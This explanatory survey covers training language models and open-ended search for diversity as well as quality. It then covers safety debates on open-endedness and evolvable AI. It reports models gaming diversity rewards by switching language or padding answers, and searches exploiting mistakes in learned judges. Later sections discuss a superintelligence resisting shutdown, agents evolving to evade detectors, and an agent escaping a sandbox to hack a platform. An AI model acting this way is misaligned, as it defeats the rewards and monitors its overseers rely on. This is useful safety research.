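It is easy to measure accurately where a robot stops, but there is no such simple way to measure whether two stories differ in a way readers would notice. QDHF and QDAIF can search for that kind of diversity because they learn from people or from text that people wrote. However, the learned measure is a new proxy, and the search can exploit its mistakes.

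The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on what the judge controls. In QDAIF, a text can win its cell because its quality score is mistakenly high. In QDHF, a mistake in the similarity model can't raise an image's quality score, but it can give a near-duplicate its own cell. OMNI rewards its agent for completing tasks, so the agent gains nothing by getting the language model to rate a task as interesting. That protection would disappear if developers trained a system to invent tasks that the language model rated as interesting.

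Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once a system optimises against it, and suggest updating it with new human judgements. The QDAIF researchers suggest using several different models as judges, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Neither team tested its suggestion. Relying on new human judgements would also make an automatic judge less appealing, because people would have to keep checking its decisions throughout the search.

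## What happens when language models are trained for diversity as well as quality?

QDAIF collects varied texts in an archive but doesn't change the language model that generates them. To get varied answers from the model itself, developers have to change how they train it, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to cause mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few high-scoring kinds. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the small open model Qwen3-8B was asked six times to name a well-received book and gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time.

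### Why training narrows a model's answers

Mode collapse can happen even when several answers earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a simplified model that picks one complete answer at a time. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the average reward the model currently earns. Training then changes the balance between two answers at the rate

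d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The formula multiplies each advantage by the answer's current probability because the model gets more practice at answers it already gives often. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 40% of the time, correct answer B 20% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The term for A is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the term for B is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so A gains on B although B is just as good. (If every answer were correct, all advantages would be zero and the formula would predict no change.)

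Sinha and colleagues correct this by dividing each answer's reward by its share of the sampled answers. If six of eight samples give correct answer A and two give correct answer B, the reward is 1/0.75, or about 1.33, for A and 1/0.25, or 4, for B. Wrong answers still get no reward, however rare they are. On a simple grid with four equally good regions, ordinary training converged on one region, while the corrected version found all four.

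Developers more often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without this penalty. The penalty preserves some of the original model's diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks, and it helps only if the original model was reasonably capable.

Mode collapse is easy to miss because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out, each answer still scores well by itself. To measure it, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is, so a reworded answer doesn't count as a new one. Their measure is the chance that two correct answers differ:

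1 − Σq²

Here q is each solution's share of the correct answers. Two solutions with equal shares give 0.5, while shares of 90% and 10% give 0.18.

Reinforcement learning lowered this measure in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B, another small model. The model solved 73 of 128 test problems in Python in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

Larger models also give very similar solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in all 1,024 attempts at 128 colouring problems, but its eight attempts at each problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. Even 512 attempts found only one to four solutions to Python problems that had several hundred on average. The researchers did not test this model before and after reinforcement learning, so only the results for smaller models show that the training reduced the variety of solutions.

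### Multiplying quality by diversity

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DARLING, which multiplies an answer's quality score by a diversity score, so an unusual answer with zero quality gets no reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements identifies which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it. For example, if two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug" and the other two are distinct, the matching jokes get 2/3 each and the others get 1.

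The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline is GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. Other language models judged the quality of the answers.

| Training | Win rate on general requests | Creative writing (Elo rating) | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.9% | 636 | 5.28 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 659 | 2.08 |
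| DARLING | 55.2% | 905 | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the original model's variety and improved quality more than training for quality alone. But Li and colleagues also removed a step in which GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Without that step, training for quality alone reached a win rate of 52.6%, so removing it accounts for more than half of DARLING's advantage over GRPO in win rate. DARLING's high variety depended on both the diversity reward and the removal of rescaling. Removing the rescaling alone raised the number of distinct answers only to 2.28, and adding the diversity reward alone raised it to 3.35.

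The method also worked when the researchers put both scores on the same scale and added them instead of multiplying. The model reached a win rate of 53.2% and gave 5.23 distinct answers.

The measure of diversity mattered more. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding sequences of four words that appeared in no other answer. On mathematics problems, the model often gamed this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. The quality score checked only the final answer, and Chen and colleagues found the same loophole with DQO.

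With the classifier, DARLING raised the share of competition mathematics problems solved in one attempt, compared with GRPO, by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Variety helps most when a model gets many attempts, because repeating a failed approach is useless.

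### Paying only for correct answers

DIVER, the method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, adds a capped diversity reward to the reward for correctness:

reward = r + λ × min(d, c) × r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, d is the answer's diversity, c is the cap, and λ is a weight that shrinks during training. One version measures diversity as the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer to the same problem. If a correct answer contains five formulas and two of them are unique, d = 0.4. With a cap of 0.3 and a weight of 0.1, its reward is 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.03.

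When the researchers gave the diversity reward to wrong answers as well as correct ones, the model increased its reward by writing longer and longer text, and accuracy fell severely. A length penalty stopped the text from getting longer, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers avoided both problems.

A version of DIVER that combined two diversity measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 40.7% for similar training without the diversity reward. On three tests outside mathematics, it averaged 58.8%, compared with 55.2% without the reward.

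Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, also reward only correct answers, but measure how surprising each one would be to an earlier version of the model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, first on worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. A frozen copy saved between the two stages serves as the reference:

1. The frozen copy gives each token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution a surprise score of −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to that token.
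2. The solution's novelty is the average of its 100 highest surprise scores. An average over the whole solution, which can run to 25,000 tokens, would hardly vary because most tokens are predictable.
3. The method compares this novelty with that of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle. It subtracts their mean m, divides by their standard deviation and limits the result to between −2 and 2.
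4. A correct solution's reward changes by 0.1 times the result.

For example, if the correct solutions have a mean novelty of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, a solution with a novelty of 7.5 gets an extra 0.15, while one with a novelty of 5 loses 0.1. The reference stays frozen so that the standard for novelty doesn't drift towards the model's current outputs.

The researchers then tested the model on 100 hard mathematics problems, although the added training had included no mathematics.

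| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 16% |
| Worked puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon a line of reasoning 80% less often. The bonus largely restored these behaviors, and Maniparambil and colleagues believe this explains the improvement. But of the 24 successful attempts at problems solved only with the bonus, just 3 contained the patterns they were looking for.

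The gain is also uncertain. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version missed, and missed 9 that the ordinary version solved, so the net gain of 7 could be partly luck. Accuracy on one type of training puzzle fell from 79.5% to 46.0%, while on another it rose from 53.5% to 66.7%.

### A quality gate for open questions

For questions without a single correct answer, a program can't check correctness. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces MoDA (Mode-conditioned Diversity Alignment), which uses a reward model to set a quality gate, a rule that pays the diversity reward only to outputs above a quality threshold. It works as follows:

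1. Before training, the original model writes five answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. These scores set the threshold for that prompt.
2. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, with the instruction "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to find its own way to make them differ.
3. The reward model scores each answer.
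4. An embedding model measures how far each answer lies in meaning from the nearest of the other five.
5. The method subtracts penalties for answers that are too long, use the wrong language, or contain formatting faults or the role's label.
6. GRPO makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Each answer's diversity score is based on the nearest other answer, so two identical answers both score zero, however different the other four are. After training, users can leave out the role to get one ordinary answer or try several roles to get a varied set.

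The reward for an answer is

r = λ_q × μ × tanh((s − τ)/σ) + λ_d × g × d + penalties

The first term rewards quality, where s is the reward model's score, τ is the threshold, and σ sets how quickly the quality reward changes around τ. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, and μ sets the size of the quality reward. In the second term, d is the distance to the nearest answer, and g is 1 if s is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The penalties are zero or negative. The researchers set the weights to λ_q = 1 and λ_d = 100.

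The threshold depends on the lowest, average and highest scores of the original five answers:

τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

If these scores are 2, 4 and 6 for the prompt "Name a shade of blue" and α = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. In the table, μ = 1, σ = 2, there are no penalties, and the scores and distances are invented.

| Answer | Score (s) | Distance (d) | Reward with gate | Reward without gate |
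|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 5 | 0.05 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
| Cerulean | 5 | 0.10 | **10.76** | 10.76 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.40 | −0.76 | **39.24** |

"Tuesday" is the most unusual answer, but it falls below the quality threshold, so it gets no diversity reward. It also loses 0.76 for poor quality, so training makes it less likely. Without the gate, it would earn by far the highest reward.

The threshold provides most of the control over quality, because once an answer reaches it, quality affects the reward much less than diversity does. In this example, an answer that just reaches the threshold and has a distance of 0.10 gets a reward of 10, while an excellent answer with a score of 9 and a distance of 0.08 gets only about 9.

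### What MoDA achieved

MoDA produced 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", compared with 18 from the original Qwen3-8B. The table compares MoDA with DivPO, the strongest baseline, which trains a model to prefer rare good answers to common poor ones. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between answers to 100 open-ended prompts, and accuracy is the average score on seven standard tests.

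| Model | Diversity | Effective number of different answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.132 | 1.83 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 2.86 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 4.40 | 73.2% |

More than four fifths of the rise in average accuracy came from two multiple-choice tests, one of common sense and one of popular misconceptions. Accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 84.5% to 86.7%, and it fell slightly on two other tests. When the models could reason before answering, MoDA raised average accuracy by one percentage point, from 75.8% to 76.8%.

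The researchers also trained versions without some of MoDA's parts.

| Training | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Plain sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
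| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With a large diversity weight and no gate, the model gave almost no correct answers when it had a role. With the gate and a weight of 100, it still answered 71.6% correctly. Small differences in this table are hard to interpret because the versions with parts removed trained for half as long as the main MoDA model. The table also lists MoDA's diversity as 0.257 instead of 0.482, which would put it slightly below DivPO.

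There is less evidence about the penalties. The researchers say that quality sometimes dropped without the language penalty because the model mixed languages, but they give no figures. For GLM-4-9B, another base model, language mixing was so severe that they increased this penalty at least a hundredfold.

### What the quality signal misses

DARLING, DIVER, the novelty bonus and MoDA all bring back a quality reward to stop the model from earning diversity rewards with useless answers, so they also bring back the quality reward's weaknesses.

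MoDA's reward model gave higher scores to long answers. The version based on GLM-4-9B learned to begin with needless phrases such as "As a model...", and its quality score on a separate test of creative prompts fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Removing these openings reversed only part of the fall, raising the score to 3.3. The threshold can't correct this kind of fault because it relies on the same reward model.

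Some of MoDA's variety also looks shallow. When asked for a well-received book, its six roles gave six different titles, but these included *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. When asked for a rum cocktail, one role suggested a mojito, while others offered apparently invented drinks such as the "Midnight Mallard". The original model wasn't reliable either, since it suggested piña coladas but also margaritas, which are normally made with tequila. But someone who wanted a drink that a bartender would know might not count an invented name as useful variety.

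MoDA's results also varied by task. When the model reasoned before answering, its diversity on the creative prompts rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. When it proposed a follow-up to a set of scientific papers without reasoning first, diversity barely changed and quality fell slightly.

### Practising old solutions

Another approach preserves variety without rewarding it. *EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) uses MAP-Elites to build an archive of correct solutions before reinforcement learning, then keeps training the model on them throughout. The paper tests this on turning plain-English questions into database queries, which can often be written in several correct ways.

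To build the archive, the original model receives a question, an existing correct query and an approach to try, and writes a new query. If the query returns the right result, it goes into a cell based on its approach and structure. A shorter correct query replaces a longer one in the same cell. The archive then stays fixed, and training minimises

L = 0.95 × L_RL + 0.05 × L_replay

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and L_replay falls as the model gives the archived solutions a higher probability. The researchers compared this method with two variants and counted the distinct correct strategies in 128 attempts, using the structure of each query to tell strategies apart.

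| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 128 | Distinct correct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |
| Practice on random correct solutions | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| Practice on the archive only before reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |

Ordinary GRPO also produced 3.0 strategies, and the best rival method produced 6.2. Most of EliteReplay's advantage over GRPO seems to come from continued practice on correct solutions, since practising on randomly chosen ones raised the number to 7.4. Using MAP-Elites to choose them added another 1.7. Practising on the archive only before reinforcement learning gave better single-attempt accuracy, but the variety disappeared during reinforcement learning.

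The extra variety helps when a question is ambiguous. For example, "employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who has ever worked there. With 128 attempts, EliteReplay produced correct queries for both meanings of 27.0% of ambiguous questions, compared with 14.2% for the best competing method and 4.2% for GRPO. The original model did so for 37.0%, so training with EliteReplay still reduced variety, but by less than the other methods.

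EliteReplay also raised single-attempt accuracy on a mathematics test from 28.3% to 35.5%, although the method trained the model only on database queries. Moussa and colleagues suggest that practising old solutions may stop the model from forgetting other abilities.

EliteReplay has no diversity reward for the model to game during training, and its archive is fixed, so the model can't add superficially different solutions to it. The quality check can still accept an incorrect query that returns the right result by coincidence.

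D'Aliberti and colleagues developed a similar method, Re:Max, which saves the first correct example of each new solution found during training and trains the model equally on all saved solutions. The method improved accuracy and variety across three model sizes. However, it needs a program that can tell whether two solutions are really different. Moussa and colleagues expect such comparisons to be difficult even for many mathematical problems, where strategies have no clear structure that a program can compare.

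## Is a search without a fixed goal harder to keep safe?

When developers train language models for diversity, they still decide in advance what counts as a good answer. Open-ended search has no fixed final goal. It is meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, and some researchers hope it will one day create general intelligence. A mismatch between what such a search favours and what people want could do far more harm than the same problem in a robot navigating a maze.

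### From what people want to what an agent wants

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive. The ideal objective is what the experimenter really wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are the pressures the search program applies. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they can learn.

| Level | Vacuum cleaner rewarded for dirt | Biological evolution |
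|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | A clean floor and no broken vases | Beneficial general intelligence (assumed for the comparison) |
| Explicit incentive | Weight of dirt collected | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | Whatever the robot learns to seek, such as dusty rooms | Hunger, sexual desire and other drives |

In an ordinary search, experimenters usually reward the result they want directly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, they have to guess which conditions will eventually lead to something good. Someone hoping for intelligence might let simulated organisms compete to survive and reproduce, but bacteria do both very well without being intelligent. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products.

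Human desires show how far agent incentives can drift from explicit ones. Hunger kept our ancestors alive by making them eat, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Birth control lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing. Any agent that learns can develop this mismatch. Open-ended search may widen it because agents and their surroundings keep changing, so a drive that suited early conditions may not suit later ones.

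Ecoffet and colleagues nevertheless regard much of the human mismatch as a success. People used reason to question their desires, and came to value love, justice and art. A society that only maximised reproduction would have eliminated most of this as waste. Much of AI safety research concerns the opposite case, a powerful machine that keeps pursuing a goal such as making paperclips even though it can understand that the goal is trivial. The usual remedy is to give the machine a better goal and make sure the machine keeps to it. Someone running an open-ended search may instead hope that the agents outgrow the incentives that produced them.

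This argument is an analogy based on a single case, and the people who judge that the case turned out well are its products. A designer who wanted humans to reproduce would count birth control as a loss of control. Agents that outgrew their incentives might also adopt values that people find terrible. Ecoffet and colleagues note that capable agents would be more likely to reach the same moral judgements as people if moral realism, the disputed view that some moral claims are objectively true, is correct.

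### Experiments they propose

The evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and instead suggest experiments on small, low-stakes systems.

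One way to test whether an open-ended search is predictable is to run it for a while, copy its state, and continue the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar agents, the outcome is fairly predictable. Another experiment is to train a controller that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and chooses the explicit incentives most likely to achieve it. This would test how well anyone could steer the search, leaving aside the difficulty of writing down what people want.

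They also propose a safety test for novelty search, in which the search must find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. The search has to predict which policies are dangerous before it runs them, because excluding a policy from the archive afterward would be too late to stop a real robot from crashing. An equivalent test for MAP-Elites lists some cells to fill with good solutions and others for which the search must never find one.

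Policies that are safe in simulation may fail on a real robot, and testing many of them physically is expensive. Researchers could instead train agents in a crude simulator and test them in a more accurate one.

### Novel, but still possible to learn from

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that superhuman AI needs open-endedness. A system that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks must also outperform them at discovery. A fixed set of training data eventually offers a system nothing new, whereas discovery requires it to propose ideas, test them and build on the results, as scientists do.

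They define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions on the expected error E:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
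- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose an engineering student studies a system that designs one aircraft after another. The table gives the student's expected errors, with invented numbers.

| Designs studied | Error on design 20 | Error on design 30 | Error on design 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The errors grow from left to right because later designs are less like those the student has seen, and they shrink from top to bottom because the student has studied more designs. A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned what static is like. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. A mouse can't learn from aircraft designs, so the system that produces them isn't open-ended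 for a mouse.

By this definition, the Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human players during its training. It kept finding winning moves they didn't expect, and they could improve by studying its games. AdA, an agent that practised on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world, met the definition for only about a month of training before novelty began to level off.

Hughes and colleagues use learnability to connect usefulness with safety. If a system's products become too complicated for people to understand, the system is no longer open-ended for them, and they can't supervise it properly. Helping people keep up would therefore make the system both more useful and safer. However, their definition of open-endedness doesn't exclude harmful products. A system that designed ever deadlier poisons could satisfy it, provided chemists could learn from each one. A system could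 also keep running after people stopped understanding it.

Hughes and colleagues do not claim to have solved these problems. They say that guiding a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended remains an unsolved problem, and that nobody should build a powerful system without an answer to such risks.

### Does unpredictable mean unsafe?

*Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same definition and argues that systems that meet it are hard to trust. If the observer's error is −log p, where p is the probability the observer gave to a product, then p shrinks as the error grows. In the aircraft example, a student who has studied five designs gives design 20 a probability of about 5% and design 40 about 0.03%. If the system made scientific discoveries instead, a later product could be the recipe for a dangerous virus,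 and nobody could have foreseen it at the start.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to an observer who stops learning. An observer who keeps studying the products predicts the next ones better, so the argument counts more against approving a system once and leaving it to run than against a system that people check continuously. A product can also be unpredictable in ways that don't affect safety. For example, nobody can say exactly where the next robot in an enclosed maze will stop, but it will be inside the walls.

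Sheth and colleagues also contrast open-ended systems with ordinary reinforcement learning, where a known reward helps people predict what an agent will do. This help is limited, since many cases of reward gaming surprised designers who knew the reward. Their stronger point is that if an agent's goals evolve, a safety test it passed earlier may no longer be valid. Several agents that each avoid causing harm may also push one another into situations where harm is hard to avoid.

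They propose several safeguards:

- **Layered supervision.** A cheap monitor checks every product and passes suspicious ones to a more capable model or a person.
- **Limited steps.** The search may explore only within a set distance of known behaviour, with a penalty for anything that looks too risky.
- **A complexity budget.** The system may not produce things faster, or make them more complicated, than people can evaluate.
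- **An evolving overseer.** A second open-ended system develops alongside the first and judges its products, or tries to predict which harmful ones it might reach.

Limiting each step resembles minimal-criteria novelty search, which gives no reward to a policy that fails a basic standard. The limit needs a measure of distance that reflects danger, since a small change to a molecule can turn a medicine into a poison. The evolving overseer would also be open-ended, so it would need supervision too.

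Sheth and colleagues also argue that a system can't have high speed, high novelty and high safety at once. This is plausible because careful checks take time, but the argument is based on reasoning rather than measurements. They acknowledge the opposing views that strict safeguards could hold back a field whose systems aren't yet dangerous, and that safeguards are futile because such systems can't be controlled.

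### Would a superintelligence have fixed goals?

Kenneth Stanley, who invented novelty search with Joel Lehman, thinks people misjudge the danger of superintelligence because they imagine a machine that pursues a fixed goal. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Stanley argued that a superintelligence will have to be open-ended because creativity is the most distinctive feature of human intelligence. Evolution and civilisation are the great creative processes, and neither pursues a fixed goal.

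On this view, survival is a constraint on evolution, not its goal, because the first cell had already achieved it. Stanley gives the example of bilateral symmetry, a body plan with matching left and right sides, which was an early step towards human intelligence. Testing the intelligence of the first flatworms with this body plan would have shown no progress.

Stanley applies the same reasoning to technology, arguing that people who devoted themselves to building a computer in 1844 would have failed because they would have neglected the curious tinkering that led to vacuum tubes. Shapira answers that those people merely lacked intelligence, and that a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and designed a modern electronic computer at the first attempt. Stanley replies that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but would still have to test them.

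Stanley and Shapira disagree here about how far thinking can replace experiments. The maze results only partly support Stanley. They show that following a misleading score can fail, but the algorithm that failed couldn't study the maze and plan a route. Shapira has in mind a system that could.

On other points they did not address each other's arguments. Shapira asked whether an AI could be far better than people at achieving goals, whether or not it was also creative. Stanley doubted it, but mostly replied that intelligence is about exploration and that optimisation is the wrong thing to measure. A system could choose its projects in an open-ended way and still carry them out extremely effectively. Novelty search, for example, had no goal in the maze but produced robots that could drive to the exit.

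Shapira also suggested that a superintelligence that became interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley thought this unlikely because the system would have many other interests, and extreme action for one would set back the others too much. This is a good reason to doubt that it would sacrifice everything for Pluto. But energy, computers and not being switched off would help with nearly all its interests, so having many interests might give it more reason to secure all three.

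Stanley himself calls open-endedness "a different kind of danger". One tentative suggestion was to require human approval for very large decisions, such as a plan to spend half the available resources on a particle accelerator. Both sides relied on analogies and intuition about what a superintelligence would do, and neither identified an experiment that could settle the debate.

### Selection by breeders and selection by survival

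Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry took the comparison with evolution further in *Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper in PNAS. They warn that if AI systems copy themselves with inherited differences, natural selection can act on them, and they could become dangerous well before they match human intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates far more intelligent animals.

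The paper contrasts selection in a breeder scenario, where people choose which systems to copy as farmers choose which cattle to breed, with selection in an ecosystem scenario, where the systems that survive and copy themselves become common, whatever people think of them. Tierra, the early world of self-copying programs, was an ecosystem in this sense.

In an ecosystem, imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of an agent are spreading, and 100 of them have an inherited trait that hides them from a detector. If the detector removes 99% of the others, about 10,000 ordinary copies remain, and the hidden copies' share rises from 0.01% to about 1%. If all the survivors then multiply at the same rate and the detector runs again, that share rises to about 50%. The effect is well established in bacteria, but applying it to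 AI assumes that agents can reproduce outside human control and pass on such traits.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding AI systems isn't safe either. Developers select the systems for intelligence, which might help them escape, unlike the traits farmers select for in animals, such as milk yield.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that greater ability doesn't by itself create a desire to escape. Chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters and are no harder to control. The PNAS paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program, as a step towards an ecosystem. But Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which versions reproduce, so it is still an example of breeding. If some systems did escape, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and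 antivirus software, which neither side has won permanently.

The comparison with chess programs is limited because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. The comparison with computer viruses may also be too reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that evolving AI could pass on what it had learned and redesign itself deliberately, rather than depend on useful random mutations.

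Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can test only how a system behaves, which makes rare failures easy to miss. If a system failed disastrously once in 100,000 runs, for example, 1,000 test runs would have a 99% chance of showing no such failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. These are the most direct experimental evidence in the exchange, though Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate copying, not evolution.

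In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that today's systems have no drives and wait for instructions. A reader objected that an agent system running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of a sealed-off computing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader argued that an AI can act against people without malice if it is very good at pursuing its goal. The objection is compatible with Boudry's view that today's AI has no evolved drive to survive, but it suggests that lacking this drive isn't enough to keep a system under control.

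Despite their disagreement, Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want complete, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, also proposes treating variants of a model as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage.

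Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They suggest checking a system for five properties: whether it can create new copies, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, whether it can produce variations, what determines which variants survive, and whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots. Tierra had the first four, but its programs couldn't leave the computer memory in which they evolved. For powerful agents, Rana and Singh would require developers to record each variant's ancestry, and would forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision.
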